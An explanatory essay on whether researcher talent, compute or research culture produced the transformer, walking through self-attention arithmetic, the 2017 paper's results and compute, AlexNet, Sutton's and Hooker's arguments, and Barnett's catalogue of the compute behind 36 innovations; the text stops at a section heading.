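# Talent, Compute or Research Culture: What Produces Breakthroughs Like the Transformer, and What That Means for Forecasting AI

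## The question and the terms it needs

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the trainable programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) as a faster and more accurate way to translate between languages. It soon became the dominant design for language models, which predict and generate text, and spread to image recognition.

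Many organisations had able researchers and fast chips in 2017, but only one group, at Google, published the transformer. In May of that year, Facebook's research laboratory published its own replacement for the translation systems of the day. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, 2017) described a network that, like the transformer, was meant to avoid working through a sentence word by word. Its design was different and never took over the field.

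Few advances since the transformer have mattered as much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the efficiency that language models gained up to 2023 from the individual changes behind it. They attribute 72% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer from the kind of network that preceded it. Most of the other changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The most likely exception is the "reasoning" model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that this step was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training effort. That is plausibly more than the transformer contributed on the mathematics and science tests it used,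 though the estimates range from almost nothing to a hundredfold.

### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as an English sentence, into an output, such as its German translation. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These are set by training, in which a program runs the network on one example after another, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English-to-German network on about 4.5 million pairs of sentences.

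The architecture of a network is the arrangement of computations inside it, as distinct from its data, size or training method. Before 2017 most translation systems were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, so they can't process the fortieth word until they have processed the thirty-ninth. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). The transformer replaces recurrence with self-attention, a computation that weighs all the items in a sequence by their relevance to one another. During training it processes the whole sequence in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of operations at once.

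Compute means the computing power that a piece of work uses. Researchers measure the total in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and hardware capacity in FLOP per second. The larger of the two transformers in the 2017 paper trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 9.5 trillion operations per second for each GPU. That total covers one training run and excludes experiment compute, the operations the group used to test ideas. One member alone evaluated "countless model variants".

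*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and adds the people who combine them.

### Algorithmic progress and compute-equivalent gain

A language model can improve because its builders spent more or because they found a better method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separate the two with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to many training runs:

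L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that no model can remove. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so lowering the loss by raising N and D requires more compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a builder reach the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues represent it as a multiplier on N and D that grows every year, as if the model had more parameters and more data than it actually does.

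Fitting this to about 230 models, they find that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a saving of about 22,000-fold, though no model in the data shows this directly. The compute that developers used grew roughly a million-fold over the same period. Ho has since pointed out, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that his method assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, and that correcting for this might make the yearly rate several times slower. He also suspects that much of the total comes from better training data, which the method cannot distinguish from better algorithms.

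The usual measure of a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, its gain is 2. In the 2017 results for English to French translation, Facebook's network took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a score of 40.46, where a higher score means a closer match to human translations. The larger transformer scored 41.8 with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so its gain over Facebook's network on that task was at least 6.5.

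Gundlach and colleagues make the definition exact. For an old algorithm A and a new one A′, the gain is a function f(C) such that training with A′ on compute C/f(C) matches training with A on compute C. This definition lets the gain vary with the amount of compute. If it does, the innovation is scale-dependent and no single number describes the gain. The transformer appears to be scale-dependent. Ho and colleagues fitted one multiplier and put its gain at about 7, with a range of 3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments to a gain of about 350 at 2023 compute levels, counting from the LSTM to an early form of transformer.

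Gains like these do not always multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, they measured a total gain of 7.9, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7. The measure also counts only operations, so a technique that runs the same operations in less time shows no gain, even though laboratories pay for machine time. Part of the transformer's appeal was this kind of speedup, which came from how well its parallel design used the chips.

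### Four accounts of what would have happened otherwise

A factor produced an advance if the advance would have come later, or not at all, without it. By this definition, the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

If breakthroughs depend on the talent of particular researchers, including their judgement about which problems deserve their time, then removing a few people from the history would delay the advance by years, because equally well-equipped colleagues elsewhere would fail to find it. Independent discovery, in which separate groups reach the same idea at about the same time, is evidence against this. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cites a list of nearly 150 examples that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles and conclude that breakthroughs tend to be multiple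 discoveries. Their criterion is looser than Ogburn and Thomas's, since they count papers that independently displace the same earlier work in later citations, even if those papers don't contain the same idea. People who discover something simultaneously have also usually read the same literature, so their agreement suggests that science could have done without either of them, but leaves open whether it could have done without the people who wrote what they read.

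If compute determines when breakthroughs happen, an advance comes soon after hardware makes it practical, regardless of who is working on it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of this view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He guessed that if he, his teacher Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never lived, deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, would have been delayed by maybe a year, and by a modest number of years at most. GPUs would have kept improving, he reasoned, and each generation would have made the decisive experiment easier. He admitted that nobody can re-run history to check. His estimate also concerns deep learning as a whole. In the same interview, he said the transformer was "not obvious for almost anyone", which fits less well with a short delay.

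Any account of an advance requires adequate hardware, so the claim to test is that adequate hardware is enough. Sastry and colleagues mention that the transformer's inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to those available before, which makes this claim harder to defend. A defender can fairly reply that a lag of a year or two still counts as "soon". A proper test therefore has to fix in advance both the date when the hardware became adequate and the longest delay that would count.

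Research culture is the freedom, incentives, time horizon and shared beliefs that determine which ideas an institution's researchers try and its managers back. If culture is what produces breakthroughs, institutions with equally good people and equal chips will still differ in what they find and pursue. This is probably the hardest claim to check, since nobody assigns researchers to laboratories at random, and good people seek out places that suit them. Google and Facebook in 2017 look closely matched, but comparing them can support any of the three explanations. Someone who favors culture will look for something about Google that made a more unusual idea easier to try. Someone who favors talent will point to the Transformer paper's eight authors. Someone who favors compute can note that "Attention Is All You Need" names three earlier designs, including one from Facebook, that also aimed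 to reduce step-by-step processing, which looks like a whole field responding to the same chips.

Large advances may also be rare and hard to find whatever the institution. More people, chips and freedom would then allow more attempts, but the gaps between successes would stay long and irregular, and which laboratory succeeded would depend partly on luck. The history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct roughly fits this pattern, with long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. If they are right, the other explanations have a problem, because with so few successes, almost any trait of the winning laboratory can be mistaken for a cause.

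These accounts can also be true together. Hardware might set the earliest date at which an advance is possible, while people, culture and luck determine how much later it happens.

### Having an idea, demonstrating it and scaling it

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three separate events as one. Someone has an idea, someone (perhaps a different person) shows that it works, and later an organisation bets on it at scale, spending far more than the demonstration cost.

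In the transformer's case, the events happened years apart. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that networks for reading comprehension and summarisation already used self-attention. They proposed dropping recurrence altogether and reported translation scores that made the proposal hard to ignore. The large increase in scale came over the next few years, much of it at OpenAI, which had not invented the architecture. Someone who credits a few gifted people may be thinking of the proposal, while someone who credits compute or corporate risk-taking may be thinking of the later scaling, so both could be right.

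Sutskever made a similar distinction when he spoke to Patel again in 2025. He said research is limited both by ideas and by the ability to bring them to life, which takes compute and engineering. In the 1990s, people had good ideas but could build only demonstrations too small to convince anyone. That had changed by 2017, though no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he equates to about two modern ones. He concludes that proving an idea does not require the largest computers. He has a stake in this conclusion, since he now runs a company with less money for compute than its biggest rivals.

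Patel reasonably objected that the transformer won the field over gradually, as people validated it with more and more compute, and that a laboratory with fifty promising ideas still has to find out which of them will last. Sutskever agreed about the history but answered that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others. Gundlach and colleagues make the objection more precise. A scale-dependent innovation can look modest in a small trial, or even worse than what it replaces, so demonstrating some ideas convincingly requires a large and expensive run.

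Forecasts of AI progress depend a good deal on which of these factors produces breakthroughs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that AI systems doing AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that this is less likely if the most important advances need a large amount of compute to show their value. In that case a shortage of chips, whether caused by export controls or a lack of electricity, would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. If talent has been scarce, millions of automated researchers might matter more than any number of chips, provided they have the judgement of the best human researchers. If research culture is the deciding factor, forecasts based only on the number of chips and researchers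 omit the most important influence on progress.

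## How the transformer was invented at Google

### The trouble with reading word by word

The transformer began as an attempt to replace recurrent networks, the standard design for machine translation in 2016. A recurrent network carries information from word to word in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each word's hidden state depends on the previous word's, so processing a single sentence uses very little of a GPU's capacity for parallel work.

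Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, explained why recurrent networks waste a chip's time in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview he gave after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Chips do arithmetic faster than they move numbers in and out of memory. When a recurrent network multiplies its list of numbers by a large table of weights, Shazeer estimates that the chip spends about 99% of the time reading the weights from memory. Engineers can run many sentences through the network together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But the intermediate results for all those sentences fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the text.

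Recurrent networks also have difficulty connecting distant words. In *Transformer*, an article for Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) gave the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the". The bank is probably a shore if the next word is "river" and probably a building if it is "road". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and that last word to determine the meaning, and the more steps there are, the harder it is for the network to learn the connection.

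Facebook's 2017 network used convolution, which processes all positions in parallel instead of one after another. Each layer combines only neighbouring words, however, so linking two distant words takes several layers. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the number of operations needed to link two words grows in proportion to the distance between them in Facebook's design, and with the logarithm of that distance in ByteNet, another convolutional network. They wanted a design in which the number stayed constant.

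### Self-attention step by step

Self-attention lets every word draw information directly from every other word. Each word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The network multiplies that vector by three tables of weights learned in training to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. By analogy, the query represents what to look for in other words, the key what the word can be matched on, and the value the information passed to other words, though training sets the numbers without giving them any meaning.

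To update a word, the network compares its query with the key of every word in the sentence, including its own. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The network divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then applies a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights that add up to 1. The word's new vector is the average of all the value vectors, using those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence stacked into tables Q, K and V, the procedure is

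Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

An invented example, the phrase "the river bank", shows the arithmetic. Each vector has two entries, so d = 2 and √d is about 1.41. In the value vectors, the first entry stands for a connection with money and the second for a connection with water.

| Word | Query | Key | Value | Scores against the, river, bank | Weights | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
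| the | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | (2.0, 6.0) |
| river | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 10) | 2, 2, 4 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.67 | (3.4, 5.0) |
| bank | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (5, 5) | 1, 4, 2 | 0.09, 0.73, 0.18 | (0.9, 8.2) |

On its own, "bank" is ambiguous, with a value of (5, 5). Its query is (1, 2) and the key of "river" is (0, 2), so their score is 1×0 + 2×2 = 4. The other two scores are 1 and 2. Dividing 1, 4 and 2 by 1.41 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. The new vector for "bank" is 0.09×(0, 0) + 0.73×(0, 10) + 0.18×(5, 5), or about (0.9, 8.2). This moves the word away from money and towards water in a single step, and it would still take one step if forty words stood between "river" and "bank".

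The division by √d matters more in real networks, where the vectors are longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In the standard transformer, d = 64, so scores typically differ by about 8. Softmax would turn a gap of 8 into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, giving one word nearly all the weight. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the extreme ratios hinder training, because slight changes to the network's weights then barely change its output, which gives the training program too little information about which way to adjust the weights.

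### Why training can run in parallel

No row of the table depends on the result of another row, so a chip can compute all nine scores in one multiplication of Q by Kᵀ, and all three new vectors in another. Modern chips are very good at this kind of work. Shazeer explained why in an interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025). Multiplying two N-by-N tables takes about N³ operations but moves only about N² numbers. The larger the tables, the more arithmetic the chip does for each number it fetches.

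Translation is more complicated because the network has to produce its output one word at a time. In the original transformer, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder uses the encoder's output to write the translation. In training, the correct translation is already known, so the decoder can receive all of it and predict the next word at every position at once. At "the", it should predict "river", and at "river" it should predict "bank". To stop the decoder from copying the answer, a mask sets the scores for all later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In the example, "river" could then use only "the" and itself. Both scores are 2, so each would get a weight of 0.5.

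The program can therefore measure the errors at all positions in one pass. A recurrent network can also learn from complete translations, but it still has to compute its hidden states one after another. The transformer's advantage mostly disappears after training. The correct translation is no longer available in advance, so the transformer also produces one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later research.

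A self-attention layer compares every word with every other word, which takes on the order of n²d operations for a sequence of n items and vectors of length d. A recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². For a sentence of 50 items and the standard transformer's vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence, ignoring constant factors. Self-attention needs more operations than recurrence only when a sequence is longer than 512 items, so the design suited translation, where sentences are short.

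The network runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. The standard model has eight, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that different heads can track different relationships between words. The attention formula ignores word order, so the inventors added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. The encoder and decoder each have six layers. In each layer, a small ordinary neural network processes every position separately after the attention step. During training, the number of steps that must run one after another depends on the number of layers and barely on the length of the sentence.

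### From a proposal to a working model

Translation systems had used attention since 2014, but almost always to aid a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues mention a few exceptions and cite *A Decomposable Attention Model*, a 2016 paper by Jakob Uszkoreit and three other researchers. Uszkoreit then proposed removing recurrence from translation too, extending an approach he had already tried on a different task.

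The best record of what happened next is a footnote on the first page of *Attention Is All You Need*, where the eight inventors describe their roles. They say that they contributed equally and that their names are listed in random order. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models.

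Shazeer joined the project after overhearing colleagues in the hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. He told The Batch that he had been working with LSTMs, was frustrated with them, and answered "Heck yeah!" According to the footnote, he proposed the division by √d, the multiple heads and the method of marking positions, and he and Vaswani became the two people involved in nearly every detail.

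Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser had both been working on related problems. Kaiser had co-written the Extended Neural GPU, which the transformer paper lists among earlier designs meant to reduce step-by-step computation. Shazeer was the first author of a 2017 paper on "mixture of experts", a way to enlarge a network without using all of it on every input. That system had the best English-to-German translation score among the earlier single models in the transformer paper's comparison, and the transformer beat it.

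The other roles had more to do with experiments and software. Niki Parmar built, tuned and evaluated many versions of the model. Llion Jones tried further variants, wrote the first codebase, and worked on fast generation and on visualizing what the attention heads did. Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto affiliate who worked on the project at Google Brain, spent what the footnote calls "countless long days" on tensor2tensor, a software library that replaced Jones's code. The group credits it with better results and much faster research.

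The footnote describes a great deal of design and testing after the hallway conversation, and the group could not have known beforehand which version would work. At some point, they began removing parts of the model to see how much each one contributed, a procedure called ablation. Jones recalled on a 2024 panel, hosted and written up by NVIDIA, that they expected the model to get worse, but it started getting better. He and the others explained that the paper's title came from realising that attention mattered most.

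The published ablations can't confirm this memory because they start from the finished design, after the superfluous parts had been removed. They do show how much some of the remaining choices mattered. With eight attention heads, the model scored 25.8 on the development set, the test sentences the group used to choose between designs. With the same amount of computation, it scored 24.9 with one head and 25.4 with thirty-two. Cutting the model from six layers to two lowered the score by 2.1 points. Replacing the sine and cosine pattern with positions learned in training changed almost nothing (25.7).

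These numbers are some evidence of how replaceable Shazeer's individual proposals were. Using multiple heads added 0.9 points, a useful gain but less than the smaller transformer's lead over the best earlier single model on the German test. The position method had a ready substitute. Dividing by √d is harder to judge, because the paper includes no run without it. Removing one piece from a well-tuned system also understates the work it took to tune it, and no ablation can measure the judgement of the person who decided what to try next.

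### The results and the machine behind them

The group put the paper online in June 2017. Its main evidence was a comparison on two standard translation tests. Scores are in BLEU, the field's usual measure, where higher is better, and the compute figures are the group's estimates.

| System | German score | FLOP for German | French score | FLOP for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 translation system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
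| Facebook's network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Shazeer's mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Several Facebook networks combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is more impressive than the French one. The smaller transformer beat every earlier system, including combinations of several networks, with about a sixth of the training compute of the best single rival. On French, where the training set had 36 million sentence pairs against 4.5 million for German, the smaller transformer came last and only the larger one set a record. The paper gives that record score as 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the text. Either score beats all earlier single models, but only 41.8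 beats the combined Facebook networks.

Uszkoreit later said on iHeart's *What's Your Problem?* that the group had reached the best score with about ten times less training compute. The table roughly supports this, though the ratio depends on the comparison. Against the combined Facebook networks, the larger transformer used about 3 times less compute on German and about 50 times less on French.

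The group also tested the model on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to see whether it could do tasks other than translation. With only about 40,000 training sentences and little adjustment, a four-layer transformer scored 91.3, beating three of the four earlier parsers that the paper lists in the same category. The fourth, a specialised design called the recurrent neural network grammar, scored 91.7, and another version of it reached 93.3. The transformer's result was early evidence that the architecture was general, because it had not been designed for parsing.

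The group trained all the reported translation models on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The smaller transformer took 12 hours (100,000 training steps of about 0.4 seconds each) and the larger one 3.5 days. The P100 was a recent chip, but the final result probably did not depend on it. The group estimated sustained speeds of 9.5 trillion operations per second for the P100, 6.0 for the older M40 and 3.7 for the K40. At those speeds, the larger transformer would have taken about five and a half days on eight M40s or nine days on eight K40s, if it had fitted into their memory. Slower chips would have mattered more during the search for a design, when every failed variant also took machine time.

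### What the Google case can and can't settle

Some of the evidence about motives dates from 2017, when the paper and Uszkoreit's blog article appeared. The notes to a podcast episode called *Attention Is All You Need, with Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit* are from about the same time. According to those notes, the inventors gave up recurrent and convolutional networks because they wanted a mechanism that runs better in parallel. So they already considered hardware important at the time.

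The hallway conversation and the surprise of the ablations are known only from interviews given years later, when the paper was already famous. By the time of the 2024 panel, most of its authors had founded companies. People can remember a successful project as more deliberate than it was. Gomez, for instance, said on that panel that the ambition to handle every kind of data had been there "on day zero". The paper does announce plans for images, audio and video, and Uszkoreit wrote in August 2017 that work on images and video had already started. This shows that the ambition existed by publication, but not that it was there from the first day. Shazeer, by contrast, told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how well a transformer trained once at great expense could be adapted cheaply to many other tasks.

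The group had plenty of talent. Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and by 2001 had built a spelling corrector based on language modelling. Kaiser and Uszkoreit had already published on related ideas. Shazeer said he had wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on methods that could never have worked because they used the hardware inefficiently. By 2017 he knew which ideas to avoid, which is a large part of what people mean by research taste.

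Google was building its own AI chips, called TPUs, but the runs reported in the paper used NVIDIA P100s, which other organisations could also buy. Both translation datasets were standard. Competitors probably lacked only tensor2tensor, software that the group had written for itself and released to the public in 2017. Shazeer gave hardware a larger role, telling Patel that "the algorithms are following the hardware". Patel asked what AI would look like if moving data had become cheap and arithmetic had stayed expensive. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, answered that systems would rely much more on looking things up in very large memories. If Dean is right, the hardware of the time favoured designs like the transformer, whoever was working on them.

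The evidence for freedom is thinner. Uszkoreit was able to start a project to replace the field's standard tool, including the kind of system Google used for translation. People from two research units worked on it, and Shazeer seems to have joined because he liked the idea. He told Patel that as a student he had expected to have to make money at a start-up before he could afford to work on AI, and that Google turned out to be "a terrific place" for it. None of these accounts describes what managers approved or refused, or how much machine time they allowed the group. Whatever freedom there was did not lead Google to exploit the result first. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives complained that the most exciting uses had appeared elsewhere.

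The group had able people, adequate machines and enough freedom to try the idea, but its success does not show whether all three were necessary or only one. Showing that freedom was necessary, for example, would require finding a group with similar people and chips but less freedom that failed. Facebook's group does not fit that description, since nothing in the published record suggests that its researchers were less free, and they produced a good architecture of their own.

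The factors also shaped one another, so they would be hard to separate even with more cases. Shazeer had left Google for a few years and came back in 2012, after he happened to sit next to Dean and the early Google Brain team at lunch and found them "a smart group of people". His return could be evidence for talent, because he was the one who came back, for culture, because the place attracted him, or for luck. The software that sped up the research was a resource, but two of the inventors wrote it. Shazeer also judged ideas largely by how well they suited what chips do well.

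Patel asked Shazeer how inevitable such ideas are. Shazeer replied that this one did feel as if it was in the air, and mentioned earlier work on networks that store and look up information by key. He added that "you need some group to go do it." Dean said that many ideas are partly in the air, but someone still has to solve the remaining piece. Neither guessed in that exchange how long another group would have taken to solve it. The shorter the delay, for example six months rather than five years, the stronger the case for hardware over the people or the place as the explanation.

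## How much computing power it takes to find a new idea

### AlexNet and the compute threshold

The clearest case of hardware determining when an advance happened came five years before the transformer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network, now called AlexNet, that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. It was a convolutional network, which looks for small patterns in each part of an image and combines them into larger ones, layer by layer. The idea was decades old. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, but in 2012 most programs that recognised objects in photographs still relied on features designed by hand.

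AlexNet had 60 million parameters, many more than LeCun's network, and learned from more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a public collection. It did not fit in the memory of one graphics card, so the group split it between two NVIDIA GTX 580s, cards made for video games, and trained it for five to six days. On the 2010 test images, its top five predictions left out the correct category 17.0% of the time (18.9% according to the abstract on the conference's website), compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published method. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a combination of several such networks had an error rate of 15.3% on the same measure, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

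Running at full speed for six days, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fourteenth of what the larger transformer took in 2017 but far more than LeCun could have afforded in 1989. Compute acts as a threshold here, because a method may need a network of a certain size to beat its rivals and look like a bad idea below that size. AlexNet offers some evidence of this, since removing any one of its middle layers lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. As chips get cheaper, more groups can afford a network that is large enough, and eventually one builds it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention into translation in 2014, has said that attention also depended on GPUs becoming good enough.

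The timing fits the compute explanation, because NVIDIA launched the GTX 580 in November 2010, less than two years before the competition. But the threshold also depended on data and network design. ImageNet dates from 2009, and with far fewer labelled images a network of that size would probably have memorised its examples instead of learning general patterns. The group also used a simpler function inside each artificial neuron, which made a small test network train about six times faster than it did with the usual function. If chips double in speed every two years, a sixfold speedup equals about five years of chip progress. Good choices by researchers can therefore change when hardware becomes adequate.

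### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), drew a general rule from cases like AlexNet in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Sastry and colleagues summarise it, AI researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into their systems by hand, but breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could use growing amounts of compute. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs that followed human ideas about good play. He thinks the lesson is bitter because hand-built knowledge helps at first, so researchers stay attached to the approach even after it has stopped producing gains.

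In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of the day, even if it is no better than its competitors. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were built to do one operation after another and ran such networks slowly. GPUs, which were later developed for video games, happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Hooker worries that current hardware is now holding back some other good ideas. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design from Hinton's group that keeps track of how the parts of an object are arranged and runs poorly on today's chips.

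Sutton and Hooker both treat compute as decisive, but their arguments lead to different expectations. If Sutton is right, a good general method should eventually win as compute grows. Hooker's argument implies that more compute of one kind mainly helps the methods that suit it, so a better method could lose for decades because nobody builds the chips it needs. AlexNet and the transformer fit both accounts. The transformer contains almost no hand-built knowledge of language, which fits Sutton's, and it runs very well on GPUs, which fits Hooker's.

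Comparing methods by the number of operations they need removes the benefit of running quickly on a particular chip. The results table in the 2017 transformer paper isn't suited to this comparison, because Vaswani and colleagues calculated its compute figures by multiplying machine time by an assumed chip speed. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains in operations and found that the transformer still beat the LSTM, by a margin that grew with scale, so its advantage went beyond suiting the chips. Hooker could still reply that researchers had spent years looking for designs that work on GPUs, and that nobody knows what the same effort would have produced on different hardware.

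### What 36 innovations cost

Sutton and Hooker both argue from examples they chose. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more systematic. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He started with two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and traced 36 innovations that their developers had used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He therefore selected ideas for their use in practice, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

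For each innovation, he estimated how many operations all the experiments in the original paper took, including ablations. Where he could, he also recorded the hardware's capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. The two measures can differ widely, as a selection from his catalogue shows.

| Innovation | Year | Purpose | FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into reusable pieces | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
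| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces recurrence with self-attention | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balances model size against the amount of data | 1.1 × 10²³ | No figure |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses the keys and values that a model stores | 1.6 × 10²³ | No figure |
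| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | No figure |

These are rough estimates. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that the final large models for German and French took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, together more than Barnett's total for the whole paper. Their figure is too high if the chips ran slower than they assumed, and his may be too low. An error of two or three times matters little here, though, because among the innovations in the catalogue whose compute could be measured, the most compute-intensive took about 200,000 times as much as the least.

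The transformer was near the low end of this catalogue for compute, and the ideas that took the most compute to find are not the most important ones in it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released three years after the transformer paper, is a transformer with 175 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model reads). At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about 7,900 times the compute that Barnett counts for all the experiments in the transformer paper. By 2024, the reported experiments behind multi-token prediction alone took more compute than GPT-3's training, even though the idea was a refinement of existing models.

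Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Nearly all of these carry out the same mathematics faster or across more chips. Because the results are identical, researchers can check them with a few training steps instead of training a full model. The tests can still require a lot of hardware. Researchers tested PTD-P, a method for dividing a model among processors, on a system with more than 5,000 times the capacity of the transformer group's machine.

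Barnett mainly asks whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He considers two caps, one equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and another of eight H100s, the NVIDIA data-centre chips that became standard around 2023. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and he extends this conclusion to American export controls on AI chips.

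Barnett's full table suggests that conclusion is somewhat too strong. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 21 of the 36 innovations took less. But those 21 include all nine with negligible operations, and at least five of those nine used more hardware than eight H100s. Only about a third of the catalogue fits within both limits. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, and 12 of these took more compute than GPT-2's training. The share that could have been developed on eight H100s is therefore probably less than half.

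Researchers with few chips could make up for some of this by running them for longer, as Barnett points out. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year. Twenty-nine of the 36 papers report experiments that add up to less than that, although some of the models would not fit in the memory of eight chips. But a group that needs a year of computing for one idea will fall behind a group that needs a week.

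Barnett also finds that the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4), excluding cases where it was negligible, while hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Chips deliver only about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

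This growth could mean that good ideas are getting harder to find, or that researchers use whatever hardware they have. Barnett finds that papers from groups with more hardware also report more operations, which fits the second explanation. Training compute grew faster, by about 4.6-fold a year, or a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, so experiments on new ideas have been getting smaller relative to the largest training runs.

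### Sutskever's argument from GPU counts

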